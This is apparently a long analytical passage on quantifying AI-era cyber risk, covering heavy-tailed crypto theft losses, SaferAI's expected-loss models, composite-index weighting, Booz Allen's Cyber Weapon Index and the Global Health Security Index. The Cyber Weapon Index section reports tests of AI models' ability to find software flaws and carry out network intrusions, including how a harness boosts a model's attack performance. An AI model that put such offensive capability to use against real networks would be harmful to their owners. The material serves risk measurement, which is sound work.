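Verizon doesn't publish the average of its claims, to keep the number from spreading on social media, but says it is in the seven figures. The average is therefore at least twelve times the median of $83,000. Such a gap is typical of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous losses make up a large part of the total.

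Verizon's other figures show how large that part must be. A tenth of claims exceeded $920,000, and 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Suppose every claim below the top 2.5% were as large as its place in the ranking allows. Together, those claims would contribute

0.5 × $83,000 + 0.4 × $920,000 + 0.075 × $5 million ≈ $785,000

to the average. To reach an average of at least $1 million, the costliest 2.5% of claims must account for more than a fifth of all losses. The true share is probably much higher, because most claims are well below these limits.

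The tail also thins out slowly. A $5 million threshold is 5.4 times as high as a $920,000 one, but losses above it are only 4 times rarer. If this pattern continued forever, each further 5.4-fold increase in loss size would add more to the average than the one before, and the average would be infinite. Possible losses are limited, so the average is finite, but it depends heavily on the very largest losses, and a few years of data may not contain any of them.

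Hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, and US authorities blamed North Korea (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). That exceeds the total for all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025, which was just over $3.4 billion according to Chainalysis figures cited by Garcia (2025) in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*. The $1.46 billion theft from the exchange Bybit alone made up about 43% of the 2025 total.

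Before October, 2026 looked like an improvement in money terms. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid counted just over $1 billion of losses in the first half of the year. Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025), which its publisher updated in November 2026, adds $387.5 million from the exchange Bitget in September and up to $130 million from owners of Coldcard devices, which store cryptocurrency offline. These sources count differently and the sum misses smaller thefts, but it gives a rough picture:

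| | Cryptocurrency stolen | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.4 billion | |
| 2026 without Binance | About $1.5 billion | Down by more than half |
| 2026 with Binance | About $7.8 billion | More than doubled |

One theft makes up about 80% of the 2026 sum, and including it reverses the trend. Blockaid also verified more thefts in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. A scorecard should therefore give the number of events and the total with and without the largest one. It should not leave out the largest event altogether, because that $6.3 billion loss is as real as the rest.

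Even the size of this one loss is uncertain. Crystal Intelligence reports that issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar) helped freeze about $3 billion within hours. If the owners get all of that back, the final loss will be about half of what the hackers took. Binance also promised to cover its users' losses, which changes who bears the loss but doesn't reduce it.

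Part of the growth in record dollar losses also comes from the rising price of what thieves take. Binance's loss is the largest on record in dollars at the time of the theft. The exchange Mt. Gox reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing in 2014, worth $460 million at the time. Crystal's dollar estimate for the Coldcard thefts implies a 2026 price of about $63,000 per bitcoin, which would make the Mt. Gox coins worth about $54 billion, or $41 billion without the 200,000 that later turned up.

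### Expected loss as a common unit

Expected loss doesn't depend on which rare events happened to fall in a particular year. In its simplest form, it is a product of four factors:

expected loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × average damage.

Suppose 10 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year, from 10 successes in 500 attempts. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, 15 groups make 75 attempts each, 3% succeed, and each success does $7.5 million of damage. The expected loss is then about $253 million a year, or 1.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 5 times as much, even though each of the four increases might look moderate on a scorecard.

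The product also makes different indicators comparable. For example, halving the chance of success exactly offsets doubling the number of attempts. Wider use of two-factor authentication would affect the chance of success, the arrest of a ransomware gang would affect the number of groups, and better backups would affect the damage. Anyone who can estimate how much each one changes its factor can express its effect in dollars a year.

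Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose half of the 500 attempts come from beginners, who succeed 1% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, and half come from experts, who succeed 3% of the time and do $9 million. The averages are still 2% and $5 million, so multiplying them by the number of attempts gives $50 million. But the beginners cause $2.5 million of expected loss and the experts $67.5 million, a total of $70 million. The product of the averages is too low because the attackers who succeed more often also do more damage per success. Calculating expected loss separately for each kind of attack avoids this error.

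Expected loss depends on the number of attackers as well as the strength of defenses, as does a company's yearly chance of a break-in. Expected loss falls by half if the police arrest half of the attacking groups and nobody replaces them.

### SaferAI's nine models

The most detailed attempt to connect AI test scores to expected loss comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies' safety rules usually depend on whether a model reaches some level of capability, which doesn't show how much harm to expect or how much a safeguard reduces it. Their models estimate yearly economic damage in dollars and leave out other harms, such as deaths.

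They built nine models, one for each scenario. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Attackers range from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the most capable government hackers ("OC" stands for operational capacity):

| Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, which tricks people with fraudulent messages |
| OC2 | Data theft with purchased passwords; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
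| OC3 | Overloading a service with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage |

Every model multiplies the same four factors as the example above. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. If an attack has six steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 26% of the time. Raising each step to 90% doubles that to 53%.

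The researchers first estimated a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents, published statistics and a review by one expert for each model. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had full access to an AI system of a given ability. They measured ability by the hardest task a system could solve on Cybench, which uses capture-the-flag puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The "state of the art" setting matched the best published results as of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" setting assumed a system that could solve all the tasks.

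No data directly links a benchmark score to the number of criminals or the damage they do, so Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor and each of five task difficulties, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. This took so much work that the study covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies.

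For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' estimates. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible yearly losses. Using one expert per run matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

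### What the models found

With state-of-the-art AI, expected loss was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest relative increase. The simulated experts attributed the phishing increase to AI's existing ability to write personalized emails and gather information about targets. Expected losses were much higher still in the saturated setting. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. The simulated experts thought that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit how many attempts attackers made.

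In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected loss fell. One explanation is that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, as the simulated experts suggested. But part of the fall came from how the experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues used a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

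Suppose the most likely damage is $10 million, with a range from $1 million to $100 million. The mean is $23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to $5 million to $15 million, the mean drops to $10 million and expected loss falls by more than half. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges this way, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

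Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was sometimes more than ten times as large. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results of the eight models (out of nine) that rely on simulated experts alone may be much too low.

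The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their estimates of these quantities moved further apart as the AI system became more capable, while their estimates of the chances of success stayed about as far apart as before. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

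The models assume that attackers improve while defenses stay the same. Murray and colleagues left out new defenses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, and they assumed that attackers can get around any safeguards. Their results estimate how much AI could add to losses if defenders didn't respond. To show which side is gaining, the models would need a second set of estimates in which defenders have the same AI.

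### Objections to using the numbers

Benchmarks can become obsolete faster than experts can update the estimates. Only about six months after the October 2025 setting, Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Anthropic's selection of Cybench challenges, which puts it close to the saturated level on that benchmark. Beyond that level, the factors tied to Cybench stay the same however capable AI becomes. Harder benchmarks would fix this, but the experts would have to redo all their estimates, and each had to give about 50 sets for the one scenario they covered. Crime changes too. Murray and colleagues give the example of the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal victims' data but now increasingly only steals it.

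Expected loss can also be the same for a routine threat and a catastrophic one. Ten successful attacks a year at $5 million each produce an expected loss of $50 million, and so does a 1% yearly chance of a single $5 billion disaster. A company could treat the first as an ordinary cost of business, while the second might bankrupt it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme events hard to judge and that their method doesn't model them separately. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed some amount. Reporting that probability next to the expected loss would distinguish these two cases, because the chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year is practically zero in the first and 1% in the second.

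A third objection is that a figure in dollars looks more precise than it is. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16, so the $50 million in the example could be anywhere from about $3 million to $800 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the product would still typically be wrong by a factor of about four. The experts' ranges aren't a reliable guide to the size of the error either. Some of the nine gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, but others hardly did.

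Murray and colleagues accept much of this. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage and consider them more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to address first. Comparisons are safer because some errors affect both estimates equally. If the estimated number of ransomware gangs is twice the true number both with and without AI, the ratio between the two expected losses doesn't change. But an error in the estimated effect of AI doesn't cancel, and the human and simulated experts differed greatly on that effect.

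Their main defense of explicit numbers is that the numbers show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may seem to agree. But if one expects 10 groups and the other 40, and their other estimates match, their expected losses are $50 million and $200 million, and they know that they need better information about the number of groups. In the study, the human experts disagreed most about quantities that hacking benchmarks don't measure, so more benchmarks alone would do little to settle those disagreements. Across all nine models, however, the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so better estimates of the chance of success would also help.

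This is a good reason to publish the factors and ranges with the total, but experts who agree might still all be far from the true value, as Murray and colleagues note. The obvious check is to compare the estimates with later losses, which is difficult when victims report only part of their losses and the largest losses are rare. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, so a decade without a disaster would be weak evidence about whether the estimate was right.

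## Weights and averages in a composite index

Expected loss can put indicators on one scale only if someone can estimate how each indicator affects the number of attacks, their success or their damage. When nobody can, people often combine the indicators by convention in a composite index, a single number computed by rescaling, weighting and averaging them. The Human Development Index, for example, combines income, education and life expectancy. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research center. It covers comparisons between countries, but most of its steps apply equally to comparisons between years.

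### From raw numbers to a common scale

The first step is to choose the indicators, ideally based on a theory of what the index should measure. This choice affects the result even before the indicators are weighted. For example, four security companies report that intruders are being found sooner, and an index that includes all four figures counts one improvement four times.

The next step is to make higher mean better for every indicator. Time to exploit can't go into an index until somebody decides whether a fall favors attackers. Days to patch is easier because fewer is better, but it can be reversed in two ways. Suppose the median falls from 100 days to 50 and then to 25. If the index subtracts the median from a fixed number, the first improvement adds 50 points and the second adds 25, half as much. If it uses the reciprocal, which measures speed, the first adds 0.01 and the second adds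 0.02, twice as much.

Rescaling then removes the units. The OECD handbook lists nine methods, of which these are three of the most common:

| Method | Rescaled value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Runs from 0 to 1 |
| z-score | (value − mean) / standard deviation | Has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 |
| Ratio to a base year | value / value in the base year | Equals 1 in the base year |

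Min-max rescaling depends entirely on the lowest and highest values. Suppose yearly thefts have ranged from $1 billion to $4 billion. A difference of $1 billion then moves the rescaled value by a third. If thieves take $11 billion the next year, the same difference moves it by only a tenth, and the scores for earlier years change too. Fixing the limits in advance prevents such revisions but requires someone to choose them.

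Min-max scaling and z-scores are both nearly useless for comparing only two years. Min-max scaling gives every indicator 0 in its worse year and 1 in its better year, and z-scores give −1 and +1. A 1% improvement then counts as much as a tenfold one. The toy calculation with Healey and Jain's three headings had the same flaw.

### A weight is an exchange rate

Most indices are weighted arithmetic averages of the rescaled indicators:

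index = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>.

If indicator *x*<sub>1</sub> falls by one unit, indicator *x*<sub>2</sub> has to rise by *w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>2</sub> units to keep the index unchanged, where *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are their weights. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) therefore treats the ratio of two weights as a rate of substitution.

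The exchange rate between two indicators in real units also depends on the rescaling. Suppose adoption of a defense has ranged from 40% to 60%, and the median time to patch from 40 to 140 days. After min-max rescaling, one percentage point of adoption equals 1/20 of the scale and one day equals 1/100. With equal weights, a one-point rise in adoption therefore offsets a 5-day increase in patching time. If the median in the slowest year had been 240 days instead of 140, one point would offset 10 days, even with the same weights.

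Most composite indices use equal weights, which the OECD warns is still a form of weighting. The result also depends on whether the rows or the headings are weighted equally. Healey and Jain's table of main propositions has three rows for threat, two for vulnerability and two for consequence. Equal weights for the rows would give threat 43% of the total and the other headings 29% each, while equal weights for the headings would give each of them 33%.

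Index builders who want unequal weights can give experts 100 points to divide among the indicators, poll the public, or derive weights from correlations in the data. The OECD considers the expert method workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. Correlations are a poor basis for deciding importance. In one index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The index may have counted one thing twice, or it may have counted two different things that usually occur together. The OECD advises looking at what the indicators mean before reducing their weights.

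### Stated weight and real influence

Paruolo and colleagues show that an indicator's weight often doesn't match its influence on a composite index, although people usually read weights as measures of importance. An indicator with a weight of 20%, for example, may account for more or less than a fifth of the result. They measure influence by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if the indicator were held fixed.

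The paper's first example is a university dean who rates staff by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1 each. The average has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications account for 7/9 of it, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the last two, but its formula gives 1/9.) Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching, despite the equal weights.

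The dean can correct this by using z-scores, which give all three scores the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, holding either one constant would reduce the variance of the index by 66%, while holding publications constant would reduce it by only 23%. This is because staff who teach well also tend to score well on administration, so knowing one of these scores helps predict the other.

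The same thing happens in published indices:

- In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total influence.
- The 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11% to 33%, but its four indicators were so closely correlated that all had roughly equal influence.
- The Sustainable Society Index gave the same weight to sustainable use of resources and to what it called a sustainable world. Fixing the first would have removed about two thirds of the variance, and fixing the second less than a tenth.

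In four of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied, no set of positive weights could have produced the stated importance.

A gap between an indicator's weight and its influence on the ranking isn't always a mistake. If life expectancy were almost the same in every country, it should hardly affect the ranking, even if everyone agreed that a year of life was worth a great deal. Its weight would still correctly express how much a year of life is worth relative to the other indicators, and would be misleading only if read as a measure of how much life expectancy affects the ranking.

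In a scorecard that follows one country over time, an indicator's influence on the index depends on how much it changes from year to year. Losses reported to the FBI grew fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The share of UK businesses with two-factor authentication is 47%, so it can only slightly more than double. In an equally weighted index of ratios to a base year, an indicator that grows like the FBI's losses would dominate one that grows like two-factor adoption.

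### How the base year can reverse a trend

Suppose two indicators, both better when higher, change in opposite directions. The first rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 40 to 20. The verdict depends on how the index combines them:

| Method, with equal weights | Year 1 | Year 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to year 1 | 1 | 1.25 | Improved |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios to year 2 | 1.25 | 1 | Worsened |
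| Geometric mean of ratios to either year | 1 | 1 | No change |

Suppose one indicator doubles between year 1 and year 2 while another halves. If both are set to 1 in year 1, they are 2 and 0.5 in year 2, and their average rises from 1 to 1.25. If both are instead set to 1 in year 2, they were 0.5 and 2 in year 1, and their average falls from 1.25 to 1. The arithmetic mean is higher in whichever year is not the base because a doubling adds 100% while a halving subtracts only 50%.

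The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. If one indicator doubles and another halves, their geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so the changes cancel whatever the base year. Fleming and Wallace made this argument about computer benchmarks in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986). Manufacturers were averaging speeds relative to a reference machine, and the choice of reference could change which computer ranked fastest.

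The geometric mean penalizes imbalance. Scores of 50 and 50 have the same arithmetic mean as scores of 90 and 10, but the first pair has a geometric mean of 50 and the second has 30. *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) lists this penalty among the geometric mean's advantages, along with robustness to rescaling. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 to make it harder for a country's high income to offset poor health. The penalty also suits security, where a very weak defense in one place can undo good ones elsewhere.

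But consistency doesn't make the geometric mean correct. If two security teams' savings change from $10 million and $40 million to $20 million each, the geometric mean stays the same even though the total falls from $50 million to $40 million. The geometric mean is also zero whenever any indicator is zero, however good the others are. And its consistency applies only to the original values. If min-max rescaling first subtracts a minimum of 10, a doubling from 20 to 40 becomes a tripling from 10 to 30.

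### Which averages suit which scales

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which averages avoid such reversals in general. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, calls an index meaningful if its ordering of situations doesn't depend on the units of the variables. This is Suppes's test applied to a whole index. The answer depends on the scale type and on whether the indicators share a unit:

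| Indicators | Example | Meaningful averages |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio scales, separate units | Days to patch and dollars lost | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio scales, one shared unit | Dollars lost to fraud and to ransomware | Many, including arithmetic and geometric means |
| Interval scales, shared unit and zero point | Two temperatures in Celsius | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales, separate units and zero points | Scores from two unrelated capability scales | None, unless one indicator decides everything |

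The last case has the simplest proof. Assume that an index is continuous and improves whenever either indicator improves. Some pairs of results must then tie, because a loss on one indicator can be offset by a gain on the other. Suppose (10, 40) ties with (20, 20). Since the first indicator has an arbitrary unit and zero point, we can relabel its scale so that 10 stays 10 and 20 becomes 30. If the verdict doesn't depend on the labels, (10, 40) must also tie with (30, 20). But then (20, 20) and (30, 20) tie, although the second is better on one indicator and equal on the other. This contradicts the assumption, so no such index exists.

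For ratio scales with separate units, suppose that multiplying the first indicator by *k* exactly offsets dividing the second by *f*(*k*). A change of units can turn any starting point into any other, so the same exchange must hold everywhere. Multiplying the first indicator by *k* and then by *m* is the same as multiplying it by *km*, which means that

*f*(*km*) = *f*(*k*) × *f*(*m*).

The only continuous functions with this property are powers, *f*(*k*) = *k*<sup>*c*</sup>. A weighted geometric mean, *x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *x*<sub>2</sub><sup>*w*<sub>2</sub></sup>, gives these exchanges, with *c* = *w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>2</sub>.

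Ebert and Welsch (2003) warn in *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität*, a German article on measuring environmental quality, that many indicators in use can lead to contradictory verdicts.

The result applies only to weights that are pure numbers and stay the same when the units change. If a government decides that one day of faster patching is worth $2 million, it can add days to dollars without contradiction, because the rate becomes $14 million per week when someone measures patching in weeks, and the total doesn't change. Expected loss works this way. So the theorem rules out arithmetic averages of unrelated units with weights that ignore the units, but it doesn't show that a 10% change in one indicator matters as much as a 10% change in another.

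Shares such as adoption percentages have no unit to change, so the theorem allows any average of them. But a meaningful statement about shares can still be wrong about the offense-defense balance, as the comparison of 80% to 95% with 30% to 60% showed.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

The consulting firm Booz Allen introduced a composite index of AI hacking ability in September 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes tests of 18 American and Chinese models and combines two scores for each:

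Cyber Weapon Index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain score) / 2.

The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. Its two tests use a small program with a planted flaw and a large library with a real one. The kill chain score measures how far a model gets through an intrusion into a Windows network, from scouting to full control, with and without a stolen password. Booz Allen checked each model's progress against network traffic and security logs instead of relying on the model's own report.

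The choice of equal weights makes no difference at the top. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, well ahead of every other model on both, so it leads at any weights. Further down, the weights matter a great deal. The table recalculates the ranks from the published scores:

| Model | Vulnerability research | Kill chain | Rank with 25% on vulnerability research | Rank with 50% | Rank with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
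| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 4 | 4 (tie) | 7 (tie) |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 8 | 4 (tie) | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 5 | 7 | 7 (tie) |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both have an index of 38, but their strengths differ. Muse Spark gained full control of the network in some attempts but was mediocre at finding flaws, while Kimi K3 was better at finding flaws but never gained full control. They tie only when the weights are exactly equal. A geometric mean would also break the tie, putting Kimi K3 at 38 and Muse Spark at 33.

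GPT-5.6 Sol never gained full control either, but it ranks above Muse Spark because its better score for finding flaws makes up for this. That ranking may be right for a government worried about new zero-days, but it seems wrong for a company worried about intruders who already have a stolen password.

The kill chain score also involves averaging. The stages of an intrusion have an order, but Booz Allen has to choose how many points each stage earns, and it doesn't publish those numbers. If the last stage earned more points, models that sometimes complete the attack would rank higher. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, was puzzled that several models appeared to have reached the objective when the report credited only one with completing the whole attack. Sanabria concluded that a model must succeed reliably to earn full marks.

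Eight of the 18 models scored zero for vulnerability research, so the kill chain score alone determines their order. A geometric mean would give all eight an index of zero, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which got into the network, would tie with Qwen3-Coder, which did not.

The index left out the most important result of the tests, the effect of adding a harness, which is software that gives a model tools and memory and keeps it on task. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with scores of 0 and 27, but a Claude Sonnet model rivaled Claude Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to a harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5. No choice of weights could have revealed this performance, since any average of 0 and 27 is at most 27, so omitting harnesses mattered far more than the weighting. Sanabria points out that the index also leaves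 out costs, and even a five-figure cost might deter many criminals.

The rankings have changed quickly. Within a week, Booz Allen had added GPT-6 Astra, which by Sanabria's reading was the second model to get full marks on the intrusion test. The October 28 update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covers 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, and newly tested models hold four of the top ten places. The highest kill chain score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70. These changes are partly due to new models and partly due to which models Booz Allen chose to test, so the index is a better guide to the best available attacker than to the average one.

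Refusals now also complicate the average. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to carry out attacks but still helped to find flaws. If a refusal counts as zero, a model that scores 60 for vulnerability research and refuses to attack gets the same index as a willing model that scores 30 on both. Booz Allen marks the refusing models with an asterisk, which is more informative than the index.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests models on a different set of tasks, 100 exercises with flaws in websites and the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Claude Opus 5 leads there too, with 22 solved, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, solved 21, and Grok 4.7 came fourth with 18. The top five in Booz Allen's October ranking are all American. The two rankings cover different models as well as different tasks, so they don't contradict each other,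 but neither supports a general claim about which country leads.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it released the index together with Guile, a product for defending against autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026). The index contains nothing about defense, so it can show that attackers have better tools but not whether the offense-defense balance has shifted.

### The Global Health Security Index

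The Global Health Security Index faced a harder test than most indices because a pandemic began soon after its first edition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how prepared they were for epidemics, based on answers to 140 questions in six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment.

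The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first with a score of 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.0. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, while New Zealand had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries. Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with the early performance of OECD members and concluded that it did not predict how well they responded.

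COVID-19 deaths are hard to compare between countries, though. Countries with good laboratories detect and report more of them, and rich countries have older populations, who are more likely to die of the disease. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by using estimates of excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal, and adjusting them for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the association didn't appear when they used the World Health Organization's or *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths. Some members of the team had also worked on the index. The evidence is therefore too weak to show either that the index predicts mortality or that it is worthless.

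The index's creators also argued that it measures a country's capacity, not whether its leaders will use it. This is a fair defense of the questions, since a country can have excellent laboratories and a government that ignores them, but a poor defense of the overall ranking, which many readers took as a forecast. They added that the United States had scored badly on access to health care and public confidence in government, two weaknesses that mattered in the pandemic. Readers who saw only the total would have missed both. A country that scores 90 in five categories and 20 in the sixth has an average of 78, and even a geometric mean would give it 70.

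### One number, a dashboard or a range

The OECD describes a long dispute between people who want a single number and people who would stop at a list of indicators. Supporters of a single number argue that it can summarize something real and that it gets the attention of journalists and politicians, who rarely study twenty separate charts. Publishing the formula also lets others criticize the weights. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them. Its readers still have to weigh the indicators to reach a conclusion, and nobody else can check how they did it.

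Opponents of composite indexes argue that the weights are arbitrary, and that a serious failure in one area can go unnoticed in a total. They also worry that officials will try to raise the number instead of fixing the problem. For a scorecard on AI-era threats, the objection about unnoticed failures is the strongest. Better detection and larger losses call for different responses, and a government can't tell from an average of the two which one it is facing.

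A dashboard also gives indicators unequal weight, because its designers choose what to include and an indicator they leave out has a weight of zero. If ten charts are about software flaws and one is about losses, many readers will think mostly about software flaws.

A middle course is to publish the indicators along with the range of verdicts that all reasonable weights would produce. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result depends on the choices behind it. The range is easy to calculate for an arithmetic average. The index changes linearly as weight moves from one indicator to another, so its highest and lowest values occur at the limits of the permitted weights.

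Healey and Jain's three headings make a simple example. Counting an improved heading as +1 and a worsened one as −1 gave a score of 1 − 2*w*<sub>C</sub>, where *w*<sub>C</sub> is the weight on consequence:

| What people agree on | Permitted weight on consequence | Range of scores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence gets between 20% and 45% | 0.20 to 0.45 | +0.6 to +0.1 | Defenders are gaining |
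| Consequence gets between 30% and 60% | 0.30 to 0.60 | +0.4 to −0.2 | Undecided |
| Consequence matters at least as much as either other heading | 0.33 to 1 | +0.33 to −1 | Undecided |
| Consequence gets more than half | Over 0.50 to 1 | Just below 0 to −1 | Attackers are gaining |

People who disagree about the exact weight can still agree on the verdict in the first and last rows. To agree on the other two, they need to settle whether consequence deserves more than half of the total weight.

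The range and the tipping point are better to publish than the share of possible weights that favor defenders, because that share depends on how the weights are drawn and is not the probability that defenders are winning. The OECD handbook describes a method in which a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each indicator and divides each number by their sum. With three headings, this method gives consequence less than half of the weight, and so favors defenders, in five sixths (83%) of draws. If the computer instead makes every combination of weights that adds up to 1 equally likely, the share is 75%.

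Besides varying the weights, the OECD recommends repeating the calculation with different indicators, rescaling methods and kinds of average, and allowing for errors in the data. In the two-indicator example, changing the base year reversed the verdict even though the weights stayed equal. In Booz Allen's tests, adding a harness did more for a model ranked 15th than any change in the weights could have.

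## Combining cyber, biological and other threats in one verdict

A much wider range of weights can be justified when a scorecard covers pandemics and propaganda as well as hacking. Even within computer security, defenders' position can improve in one area while it worsens in another.

### Levels within computer security

Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, argues that the useful question is which conditions give attackers or defenders the advantage. Healey separates five levels of analysis and illustrates them with the log4j flaw, which was disclosed in December 2021 and affected hundreds of millions of devices.

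| Level | What it compares | Example with log4j |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | One system and a threat to it | Patching a single machine |
| Dyadic-actor | One attacker and one defender | Russian military intelligence uses the flaw in a particular operation |
| Operational | Rival hacking forces that contest networks day to day | US Cyber Command tries to stop that operation |
| Strategic | One country's campaigns against another | Russia sabotages Ukrainian computers before or instead of an invasion |
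| Systemwide | All attackers and all defenders | The global push to patch tens of millions of machines |

The verdict can differ between levels. Suppose 1,000 companies are split evenly among ten programs, each with a 10% chance a year of a disastrous flaw. If all the companies switch to one program with a 5% chance, each company's risk halves, so defense improves at the asset level. But the chance that at least half the companies are hit in the same year rises from about 0.16% to 5%, because they now share every flaw. Healey cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once a single exploitable flaw was present in 43% of machines.

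Even the number of attacks depends on the level at which they are counted. One of the most complete datasets on conflict between states had 267 cyber incidents over a decade, while a leading security database confirmed nearly 30,000 in a single year. Healey asks whether to count the Russian intrusion into the software company SolarWinds as one campaign, 110 active intrusions or 18,000 dormant ones.

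### Forty-four effects and no single answer

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 propositions about what makes cyber conflict distinctive. Lohn then considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 expected effects. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, sorts these effects into five groups: changes to the digital ecosystem, the hardening of systems, tactics, attackers' incentives and opportunities, and strategic effects on conflict and crisis.

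Many of the effects come in opposing pairs. AI will make the digital world larger and more complex, which gives defenders more to protect, but it may also reduce the number of network connections they have to watch. It could replace error-prone people with software that has vulnerabilities of its own. CSET concludes that there is "no single answer" to whether AI will make offense or defense dominant. Counting the effects on each side wouldn't settle the question, since one large effect could outweigh ten small ones. Lohn describes the individual assessments as preliminary.

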